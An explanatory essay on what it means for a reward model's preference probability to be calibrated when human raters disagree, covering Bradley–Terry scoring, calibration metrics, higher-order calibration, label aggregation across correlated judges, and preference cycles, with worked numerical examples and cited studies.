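# What calibration means when the target is a distribution of human judgments

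## What a reward model's preference probability is, and what calibration measures

A reward model scores the responses of a language model, the text-generating system behind a chat assistant, by how much people would favour them. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Its scores then replace human judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The difference between two scores also gives a probability, say 0.7, that response A is better than response B. Such probabilities are calibrated if events rated at 70% happen 70% of the time. Checking this for a reward model requires deciding what counts as the event, because people who compare the same two responses often choose differently.

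### From comparisons to a probability

Developers ask raters to compare responses because comparing is easier than scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still pick the more accurate or safer of two with confidence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an early account of how such comparisons are collected. Paid crowdworkers chatted with an assistant about anything they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one before continuing the conversation from it. The interface also recorded how strong the preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated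 all the rest as wins of equal weight. Developers commonly discard preference strength in this way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point and eight-point scales whose answers developers reduce to a binary signal before training.

Each comparison is stored as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, usually with no record of how anyone else would have chosen. In Anthropic's setup, the worker who held the conversation was the only one to judge it. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per comparison, but keeps only one vote at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when developers have several votes, the standard practice is to train on the majority choice. This majority label is the same whether the vote was three to one or four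 to none. A soft label records the share of votes for the chosen response, which is 0.75 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Public data for soft labels is scarce. MultiPref covers about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 covers about 12,000, each rated by three to five people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) could use only a small part of one of its source datasets because most comparisons in that dataset had a single labeller. Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI-generated comparisons in the latest models.

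To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength s, and makes the probability that A wins equal to A's share of the combined strength, s_A / (s_A + s_B). If each strength is written as e^r, where the score r can be any number, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

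Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 0.85 gives 0.70, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the lead, so scores of 2.85 and 2 give the same probability as 102.85 and 102, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

A reward model is a language model with a small added component that outputs a score r for a prompt and a response. For each recorded comparison, training computes the log loss, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model gave a probability of 0.7 to the response the rater chose, the loss is 0.36. If the rater chose the other response, to which the model gave 0.3, the loss is 1.20. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Lambert writes that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that "a judge prefers" one item to another. The formula does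 not specify the judge, and training fits the model to whatever labels the dataset contains.

Some developers have moved from scalar scores to AI judges, which are language models that compare or rate responses in place of human raters (also called autoraters or LLM-as-a-judge). *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that Bradley–Terry models remain the default, while DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 learned from judges that use written rubrics. Neither model's developers report whether the judge's scores are calibrated. To get a preference probability from a judge, one can ask it to state a number, count how often it picks A over repeated runs, or read the probabilities it assigns to the answers "A" and "B". Each method gives a probability of the same form as the reward model's, and raises the same question of what that probability should match.

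### Calibration, and how to score a forecast

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. To check a reward model in the same way, we take all the comparisons to which it assigned a probability of 0.7 and count how often the predicted event occurred. This check works only for groups of predictions, not for a single forecast of 0.7.

Grouping can also hide errors. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, imagine two equally common kinds of day that both receive a 30% forecast of rain. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecasts are calibrated but wrong for every day. A per-item match, which requires each prediction to equal the true probability for that case, guarantees calibration but is stricter.

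Few predictions have exactly the same value, so analysts group them into bins. The invented example below covers 1,000 comparisons. For each, the reward model assigns a probability to the response it scores higher, and the analyst checks whether a human rater chose that response.

| Stated probability | Comparisons | Average stated | Rater chose that response | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
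| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 108 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 126 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 138 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 154 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 200 | 0.95 | 166 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the average stated probability, with one point per bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The points here fall below it, and the gap grows as confidence rises, which indicates overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. In the table all bins are the same size, so the ECE is the plain average of the last column, 0.058. Which response in a preference pair is called A is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, counts every pair in both orders, with the label reversed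 the second time.

Bai and colleagues drew a version of this diagram for their own reward models. For each difference in score between two responses, they plotted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored one, with the Bradley–Terry curve in place of the diagonal. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Calibration mattered to the researchers because they were about to use the scores as rewards. If the scores are calibrated, a given gain in reward predicts how often people will prefer the new model, at least for people like the crowdworkers and for scores within the tested range.

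A reward model can have a low ECE without distinguishing close comparisons from lopsided ones. In the table, raters chose the higher-scored response in 692 of the 1,000 comparisons, so a model that always gave that response a probability of 0.692 would have an ECE of zero. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to choose between methods. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. Thies and colleagues computed the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must find the best of four responses, and found that it correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy. The correlation was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

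Proper scoring rules fix this defect. They score each forecast against the outcome, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Let p be the forecast and y the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log score is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Lower is better for both. If an event happens in 60% of a large group of cases, forecasting 0.6 every time gives an average Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 0.5 and 0.33 for forecasting 0.9. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. If the forecast is 0.99 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, just under its maximum of 1, while the log score is 4.6 and has no maximum.

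The Brier score and the log score both reward a forecaster for telling cases apart as well as for calibration. If every prediction in the table sits at its bin's average, the overconfident model has a Brier score of 0.208 and the model that always gives 0.692 has 0.213. Lower is better, so the overconfident model ranks first, the reverse of the ranking by ECE. The log loss used to train reward models is the log score, so training moves the probabilities towards the label frequencies in the data. Whether those are the right frequencies depends on who labelled the data and whether the developers had already replaced the votes with majority labels.

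### What 0.7 would have to match

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to appeal a parking fine. Response A is thorough and ends with a link to an official form. Response B is shorter and has no link. Of ten raters, seven prefer A and three prefer B. A reward model assigns a probability of 0.7 to A being preferred over B.

The reward model's probability of 0.7 that a rater prefers response A matches the tally, in which seven of ten raters chose A. It cannot equal an eleventh rater's choice, because that rater will pick either A or B. If A contains a dead link that none of the ten raters tried, better-informed raters might have preferred B, in which case 0.7 favors the wrong response.

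The difference matters in practice for the oversight of AI systems because the same probability is used for several purposes. Developers use it as the reward in training and cite it when they report how good a system is. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) examines its use in deciding which cases go to human experts. A probability that accurately reflects the raters' tally may still be a poor guide to whether an expert should look at the answer.

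The tally of ten votes is only an estimate of the population split, written π(x), where x is the request together with its two responses. The split is the share of a stated population that prefers A to B, or the probability that a rater drawn at random from that population does. The notation comes from Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), who call in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* for models to match this distribution on each item. A model can output 0.7 because it has learned that people split 70 to 30 on such a pair, or because it has learned little about how they split. Lail separates pool disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty), which more labels can't remove, from model ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which is the judge's uncertainty about the pool's split and which more labels do reduce.

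The definition of π(x) doesn't specify the population of raters, and the choice of population changes the answer. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A population can also be much smaller than the size of a dataset suggests. At one stage of the Anthropic project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data, and the company's own researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) lacked datasets with enough raters per item, so they collected votes from a Google language model instead of people, with the model taking on a randomly sampled persona each time.

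The single vote, written Y, is the eleventh rater's choice, with 1 for A and 0 for B. If the rater is chosen at random from the population, Y is 1 with probability π(x), which is how Li and colleagues model it. If the rater is a particular person, such as the user who will read the answer, the relevant probability is that person's own, which may be far from 0.7. The definition of Y therefore has to specify the rater. Specifying a group is not enough, even a group of specialists, since Jha found that the two experts assigned to the same MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The definition may also need to specify the occasion, because the same person can rate the same item differently on another day.

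The idealized verdict, written V, is the answer that error-free, fully informed or reflective judges would give. When V is the target, a probability of 0.7 expresses confidence that A is the better response, and a model is calibrated if A is better in 70% of the cases where it assigns that probability. Examples of votes that differ from V are easy to find. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking from them, and found that they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work.

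Nobody observes V directly, so evaluators substitute something observable, and each substitute implies a different ideal judge. For mathematics problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor use the answer key, so about 80% of the responses that receive 0.8 should be correct, whatever raters think of them. Elsewhere, evaluators often use the majority label, which in the parking example would record A as simply correct despite its dead link. The ideal judge might instead be a domain expert, or an ordinary rater with more time. For numerical ratings, Lail offers a version of the latter, which is the score that a given annotator would settle on "given unlimited care". This removes errors from slips and haste but not differences of taste, so ten careful raters could still split on the parking fine, and V would then be a separate answer for each rater.

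## How the three targets are related mathematically

Let f(x) be the preference probability that a reward model gives for comparison x. If the rater is drawn at random from the population, the average vote on x equals the population split, so E[Y | x] = π(x). The definitions don't relate either quantity to the idealized verdict V, so inferring V from votes requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

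### Calibration constrains only the average split

In symbols, calibration to single votes is E[Y | f = p] = p for every probability p that the model gives. One can take this average in two stages, first over the raters of each comparison and then over the comparisons. Averaging over raters turns each vote into a split, which gives

E[Y | f = p] = E[π(x) | f = p] = p.

Calibration to votes therefore requires the splits in each group to have the right mean. It doesn't restrict how they spread around that mean.

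A model predicts a 0.5 probability that a rater will prefer A for every comparison in two sets of 1,000. In the evenly split set, raters divide 50/50 on every comparison. In the unanimous set, everyone prefers A in 500 comparisons and everyone prefers B in the other 500. If an analyst collects one vote per comparison, about half the votes go to A in either set, so the model is calibrated on both. It also achieves a per-item match on the evenly split set, but on the unanimous set every prediction differs by 0.5 from the share of raters who prefer A.

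A calibrated model can pick the majority's choice every time and still give the wrong probability for every item. This happens if it gives 0.7 to a group of items, half with a split of 0.6 and half with a split of 0.8. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, found that published accounts often confuse a calibrated score with the true probability for an individual case.

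Calibration to the idealized verdict has the same form, E[V | f = p] = p. A model can meet both conditions only if the average split equals the average verdict among comparisons that receive the same prediction, and the two can differ. If 70% of raters prefer A in each of 100 comparisons and A is better in all 100, a prediction of 0.7 is calibrated to the votes but far too low for the verdict. For the same reason, a model that matches every split exactly can fail a calibration test against majority labels.

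### Why scores on single votes still track the split

Although calibration ignores the spread of the splits, the Brier score doesn't. Write the error on one vote as f − Y = (f − π) + (π − Y), square it, and average over raters. The cross term 2(f − π)(π − Y) averages to zero because the average of Y is π. What remains is

E[(f − Y)² | x] = (f − π)² + π(1 − π).

The first term is the squared distance from the prediction to the split. The second is the variance of a single vote, which no model can change. Suppose the true split on the parking-fine comparison is 0.7, so the variance of a vote is 0.21. A prediction of 0.6 then has an expected Brier score of 0.22, of which 0.01 comes from its distance to the split. A developer with one vote per comparison never observes the splits, but with enough comparisons can still rank models by how close their predictions are to them.

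The log score has the same property. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, show that the log loss depends linearly on the label, so any two labelling schemes with the same average label give the same expected loss. Training on single votes and training on the exact splits therefore move a model towards the same probabilities. Finer labels still help when data is limited, because they are less noisy. The result depends on what they call the "wisdom of the crowd" assumption, that each label is an unbiased draw from the population's preference.

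Majority labels violate that assumption. If 70% of the population prefers A, the majority of three random raters prefers A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and the majority of five with probability 0.837. A model that fits such labels perfectly therefore predicts 0.784 or 0.837 instead of 0.7, depending on the number of raters.

A good ranking of models doesn't show how good the best one is. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 may have probabilities that nobody could improve, or poor ones on a task where a score near zero was possible. They use a three-part decomposition to separate these cases. Let C be the average split among the comparisons that receive the same prediction. Then

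average Brier score = E[(f − C)²] + E[(C − π)²] + E[π(1 − π)].

The calibration loss, E[(f − C)²], measures how far predictions are from the average split in their group. The grouping loss, E[(C − π)²], measures how much the splits vary within a group. The irreducible loss, E[π(1 − π)], is the vote variance again. For the model that always predicts 0.5, the three losses are as follows.

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
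|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split set | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unanimous set | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The totals are equal, but 0.25 is the best possible score on the evenly split set. On the unanimous set, a model that recognized which comparisons favour A would score zero.

Averaging several votes per comparison shrinks the irreducible part of the error but doesn't remove it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that when the label is the share of n raters who chose A, the measured squared error equals the true squared distance to the split plus a constant, which is the average of π(1 − π)/n. With four raters and a true split π of 0.7, even a perfect model would have a measured squared error of about 0.05.

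### What a second vote adds

Finding the irreducible loss, and therefore the model's distance to the split, requires at least two votes on the same comparison. Two random raters disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), so half the disagreement rate estimates the irreducible loss. If pairs of raters disagree on 40% of comparisons, that loss is 0.20, and a model with a Brier score of 0.23 has an average squared distance to the split of 0.23 − 0.20 = 0.03.

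A second vote also separates the two sets of comparisons. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues explain this with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024). In their example, a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Either every scan with that prediction is ambiguous, or half are clear positives and half are clear negatives, and the model can't distinguish them. One doctor's opinion per scan produces an even mix of labels in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no are equally common if the scans are ambiguous, but the doctors never disagree if the scans are clear.

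If a fraction π of raters would choose A in a comparison, two random raters both choose A with probability π², so the rate of double votes for A in a group estimates the average of π². Subtracting the square of the average split leaves the variance of the splits, which is the grouping loss. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains models to predict both votes, letting them see the first before they predict the second. A model that already has the right split for each comparison gains nothing from seeing the first vote. On the evenly split set, the chance that the second rater picks A stays at 0.5 after the first has picked A, while on the unanimous set it rises to 1. The variance of the splits equals p × (p′ − p), where p is the chance of A before seeing a vote and p′ is the chance after seeing one vote for A. That gives 0 for the evenly split set and 0.5 × 0.5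 = 0.25 for the unanimous set. The paper proves that a model calibrated on pairs of votes reports the correct mean and variance of the splits in each group, and that the converse also holds.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalize this to higher-order calibration. Their predictor outputs a distribution over possible splits instead of one probability. It is higher-order calibrated if the true splits, among all comparisons that receive the same output, follow that distribution. The correct output for the evenly split set puts all its weight on a split of 0.5, and the correct output for the unanimous set puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1.

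Nobody observes the exact splits, so kth-order calibration uses k votes per comparison. It requires the predicted distribution of vote counts to match the observed one. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it slowly approaches the full condition. For a choice between two responses, the remaining error in the distribution of splits is at most 1/(2√k) on average, which is 0.25 with four votes and 0.05 with a hundred. Small values of k are still useful because k votes determine the first k moments of the distribution of splits, and the first two moments give its mean and variance.

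The reward for meeting the condition is a guaranteed decomposition of uncertainty. For a group with average split p, the variance of a vote divides exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[π(1 − π)] + Var(π).

E[π(1 − π)] is pool disagreement, and Var(π) is the part of model ignorance that comes from treating different comparisons alike. If the predictor is higher-order calibrated, its estimate of pool disagreement equals the true average over the comparisons that receive the same output. For this squared measure, two votes per comparison are enough. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arose, whereas Bayesian methods and ensembles of models can't offer a guarantee without one. Johnson and colleagues give an example in which an ensemble and a Gaussian process both become confident in wrong probabilities because neither can fit the true pattern. The guarantee holds only for averages,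 so one comparison in a group may be far more contested than the group's estimate. A later section covers how to use this decomposition to choose cases for experts.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on photographs rather than preferences, using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images each labelled by at least 50 people. They trained an image classifier on ordinary single labels, used half of CIFAR-10H to estimate the distribution of human labels within groups of similar predictions, and tested on the other half. Estimates of pool disagreement improved as the number of labels per image rose, with a clear gain beyond two. The measure of disagreement was Shannon entropy, for which two labels per image aren't enough even in theory. The images with the highest share of model ignorance were mostly oddly angled or tightly cropped but easy for people to recognize, while those with the highest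 share of pool disagreement were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

Preference data rarely permits this analysis. Even MultiPref has only two votes per comparison from each of its two populations, crowdworkers and experts. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a bound under which roughly 1,000 doubly rated comparisons per group of predictions are enough to keep the error in the distribution of vote shares below 0.05 with 95% confidence. MultiPref's roughly 10,000 comparisons would cover about ten groups.

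### From a split to a verdict

Votes determine only the split, however many an analyst collects. To get from the split to V, the analyst needs a model of how the votes depend on the right answer. The simplest model assumes that each rater picks the better response with probability 0.7 and that raters err independently. Suppose A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, and seven of ten raters choose A. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, and each vote for B divides them by the same number. The odds are then (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6, or a probability of about 97%.

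The same ten votes thus support a prediction of 0.7 for an eleventh rater and 0.97 for the verdict. The verdict's probability also depends on the starting odds, and falls to 0.88 if responses like A turn out better only 20% of the time. Only the lead of four votes matters, not the size of the panel, so a 4–0 vote gives 0.97, and so does a 52–48 vote among a hundred raters. The 52–48 result depends on the strong assumption that every rater is right 70% of the time on every comparison. If that were true, large panels would split close to 70/30 or 30/70, a 52–48 vote would almost never occur, and the majority would almost always identify V.

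This way of inferring answers from fallible raters goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which addressed errors in patient records. The method estimates each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers. In a common implementation, it starts with the vote shares as provisional answers, estimates how often each rater departs from them, recomputes the answers with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. A rater with accuracy a gets weight ln(a/(1 − a)), so one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

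Researchers now apply the method to AI judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it to rank items by the risk that a panel's verdict is wrong, and states its central assumption, that the judges' votes are independent once the true label is fixed. The votes alone can't determine which label is which, because a model that reverses the true label on every item and treats every accurate rater as inaccurate fits the data equally well. The paper resolves this by assuming, without testing, that the majority is right more often than not.

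Shared errors break the inference. Suppose that one comparison in ten has a hidden defect, such as a dead link that few raters test, which lowers everyone's chance of choosing the better response from 0.7 to 0.3. A 7–3 vote for A can then arise because A is better, or because A has the defect. The odds become

(0.9 × 29.6 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 29.6) ≈ 6.9,

a probability of 87% instead of 97%. Extra raters hardly help. As the panel grows with the same 70/30 split, the odds approach 9, so the probability never passes 90%. The larger panel measures the split more precisely, but the defect has moved the split itself.

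*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine AI judges from seven model families. Most of the tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had labels from 100 people, whose majority served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, n/(1 + (n − 1) × correlation), nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 0.02% for independent judges. On a test of pairwise preferences, the nine judges were equivalent to two independent ones.

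The Dawid–Skene method didn't fix this. On the main dataset it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote, and at best it closed about a tenth of the gap. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three raters in which the method is given each rater's exact accuracy and still assigns the wrong answer a probability near 1. They do better on three real datasets by modelling how the judges' votes are correlated, which can help when the pattern of agreement depends on the true answer. Kohli found one correlation-based weighting that closed a fifth of the gap on one dataset and made results worse on another.

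Human raters also share errors, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on these items are worth between four and six independent ones, assuming annotators are interchangeable. Reducing the evidence in the 7–3 vote by the same proportion roughly corrects for this and lowers the 97% to between 80% and 88%. With judges as correlated as Kohli's, the figure would be 69%, no better than a single vote. These corrections treat the majority of 100 people as the truth, so an error shared by most of them would count as a correct answer. The numbers therefore probably understate the problem for V.

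Limited attention can also separate the split from the verdict. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a vote by

ln(π/(1 − π)) = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find after full deliberation, β is the attention the comparison receives, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If V is the answer after deliberation, it depends only on the sign of Δ. A small difference that everyone notices (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) and a large one that most people miss (Δ = 2, β = 0.1) both give a split of 55/45. If nobody pays attention to substance (β = 0) and the default is 0.85, 70% of raters prefer A whatever its merits. Xing proves that the votes can't separate value, attention and default without further restrictions, no matter how many there are.

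Measurements other than votes may help. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response time carried some, falling from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Comparing two chatbot answers is a much more complex task, and slow responses there may have other causes.

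### What one scalar score cannot represent

So far f(x) could take any value on any comparison. A Bradley–Terry reward model is more restricted, because its probabilities depend only on differences between scores. This restriction has no effect when each prompt has only two responses, since a suitable difference in scores can produce any split. With three responses, the probabilities for the three pairs constrain one another.

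Adding a template letter, C, to the two answers about the parking fine, A and B, can make the majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This happens even though each person's ranking is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use this example, known as the Condorcet paradox, and prove that a scalar reward can reproduce the direction of every majority preference only if no such cycle exists.

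The Bradley–Terry formula makes the conflict easy to see. A split of 2/3 requires a lead of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the scores would have to satisfy

r_A − r_B = r_B − r_C = r_C − r_A = ln 2.

The three differences on the left add up to zero for any scores, but the required leads add up to 2.08, so no scores fit exactly. More generally, Xing states that an exact fit exists only if the log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

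Training still produces scores for the three responses. When every pair is equally common in the data, the scores that minimize the log loss make each response's predicted share of wins equal its actual share. In the cycle, each response wins 2/3 of one pairing and 1/3 of the other, which is half overall, so all three scores are equal and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. Each prediction is off by 1/6, and more data from the same raters won't change that. An analyst who counts every pair in both orders would still find the model perfectly calibrated.

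Scores can also go wrong when the majorities don't form a cycle. In an example from Xing, with round numbers, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A beats both rivals, but B's large margin over C gives it more wins in total, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first and predicts that only 47% prefer A to B. The model cannot reproduce the actual splits because it assumes that leads add up. If A leads B by a little and B leads C by a lot, A must lead C by even more. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, points out that real choices can systematically violate this rule when people attend to different qualities in different pairings.

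How often this matters is uncertain. When Liu, Long and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if raters' rankings are random draws from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly favoured. Real preferences are more orderly. Xing tested whether one score per language model could explain the win rates in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models. After filtering, 15,001 votes on 74 pairings remained. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise, and the best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win. These votes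 also pool many prompts, so they are weak evidence about cycles among the answers to a single request. Measuring those cycles would require many raters on several pairs of answers.

A scalar score naturally represents V if the ideal judge has a consistent ranking, but it can fail to match the splits of a mixed population, which may form cycles. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model can express cycles and also keep the concave log-likelihood that makes Bradley–Terry scores easy to fit. An AI judge that reads both responses together can in principle give any probability for any pair, but it doesn't provide a single score to use as a reward.

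*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* keeps scores but uses several reward functions, and takes the weighted share that scores A higher as the preference probability. Three equally weighted functions, one for each group in the cycle, reproduce the 2/3 splits exactly. The paper proves that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, though finding a set with zero error is computationally intractable in general. In its experiments, two to four functions often came closer to the observed vote shares than any single function restricted to predicting 0 or 1. Because of that restriction, the result doesn't show an advantage over ordinary Bradley–Terry probabilities.

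A set of functions can match every split and still not correspond to the actual groups of raters. Suppose half the raters rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. They split 50/50 on every pair. A population in which all six rankings are equally common produces the same splits, but a third of its raters put B first, while nobody in the first population does.

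## The case for matching the split among raters

Researchers who want a preference probability to match the population split argue that disagreement is part of the right answer. If seven of ten raters prefer response A to the parking-fine question, then on this view a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 is right and one that gives 0.99 is wrong, even though both pick the same response. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) write in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* that for ambiguous data, "the annotation distribution itself is the ground truth". Majority voting treats each vote as an imperfect measurement of one true label, but they argue that when even experts keep disagreeing, the concept itself is often ambiguous. If three people label a blurry photograph "cat" and two label it "dog", the three-to-two vote describes the photograph better than the label "cat" does.

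Li and colleagues add practical reasons for matching the split when an AI judge compares responses. If the judge names only a winner, readers can't tell which verdicts are contested, and the minority's view disappears from the record. Whenever people disagree, a bare verdict also has a worse expected score than the actual split under any strictly proper scoring rule. If 70% of people prefer one response, forecasting 1 has an expected Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for forecasting 0.7.

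### How a perfect prediction fails the usual test

The argument about calibration began in 2022, when Baan and colleagues proposed that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts the exact share of people who choose each label. This requirement sounds hard to reject, but the usual test violates it by treating the majority label as correct. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons that all split 70/30, a model that always gives A a probability of 0.7 has an accuracy of 100% and an average confidence of 70%, so its ECE is 0.30. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to give A a probability of 1, which would misdescribe the raters.

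Baan and colleagues measured the effect on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of about 4,600 items. Most of the items are natural language inference problems, in which annotators read a context and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The dataset includes only items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Some were still clear to the new annotators. All 100 accepted the statement that a man is running when the context was that a man running a marathon talks to his friend. Other items split the annotators almost evenly. In one, the context was an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and the statement was that she is sewing. 35 annotators chose "correct", 34 chose "incorrect" and 31 chose "neither".

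The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on this task and tested it on about 1,500 of the items. They compared it with a perfect predictor that outputs the recorded label shares. They also applied temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two responses, a temperature of 2 would halve a raw-score lead of 2 and lower the leading response's probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The last column of the table shows how much probability, on average, would have to move to other labels for the prediction to match the annotators.

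| | Accuracy against majority label | ECE | Average distance from human label shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Perfect predictor | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

The perfect predictor has the worst ECE of the three. Its accuracy is 1, so its ECE of 0.25 means that the largest label share averaged 75%. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but hardly moved its predictions closer to the annotators' distribution. It left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer that RoBERTa matched almost exactly, because a single temperature lowers confidence on every item, including those where all annotators agree. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, so a badly chosen temperature doesn't explain the small gain in the last column.

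To show what a realistic optimum would look like, the researchers drew 20 of the 100 labels for each item and used each label's share of that sample as a prediction. Two such samples had nearly identical patterns of error. Measured by KL divergence, RoBERTa's pattern was more than 150 times as far from one sample's pattern as the other sample's was, with or without temperature scaling.

ChaosNLI exaggerates the problem for ordinary language tasks because its creators selected contested items. Preference data is just as contested without such selection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* reports that an average of 63% of raters take the majority side in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. A model that reproduced the vote shares exactly would have an ECE against majority labels of about 0.37 on MultiPref and 0.26 on HelpSteer2, if ties counted as correct.

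The title of the 2022 paper, an instruction to stop measuring calibration when humans disagree, goes further than the argument requires, since the problem is the majority label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but check each prediction against the label of a randomly drawn annotator. A perfect predictor passes this test. In an example they constructed, with one cluster of items split 70/30, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

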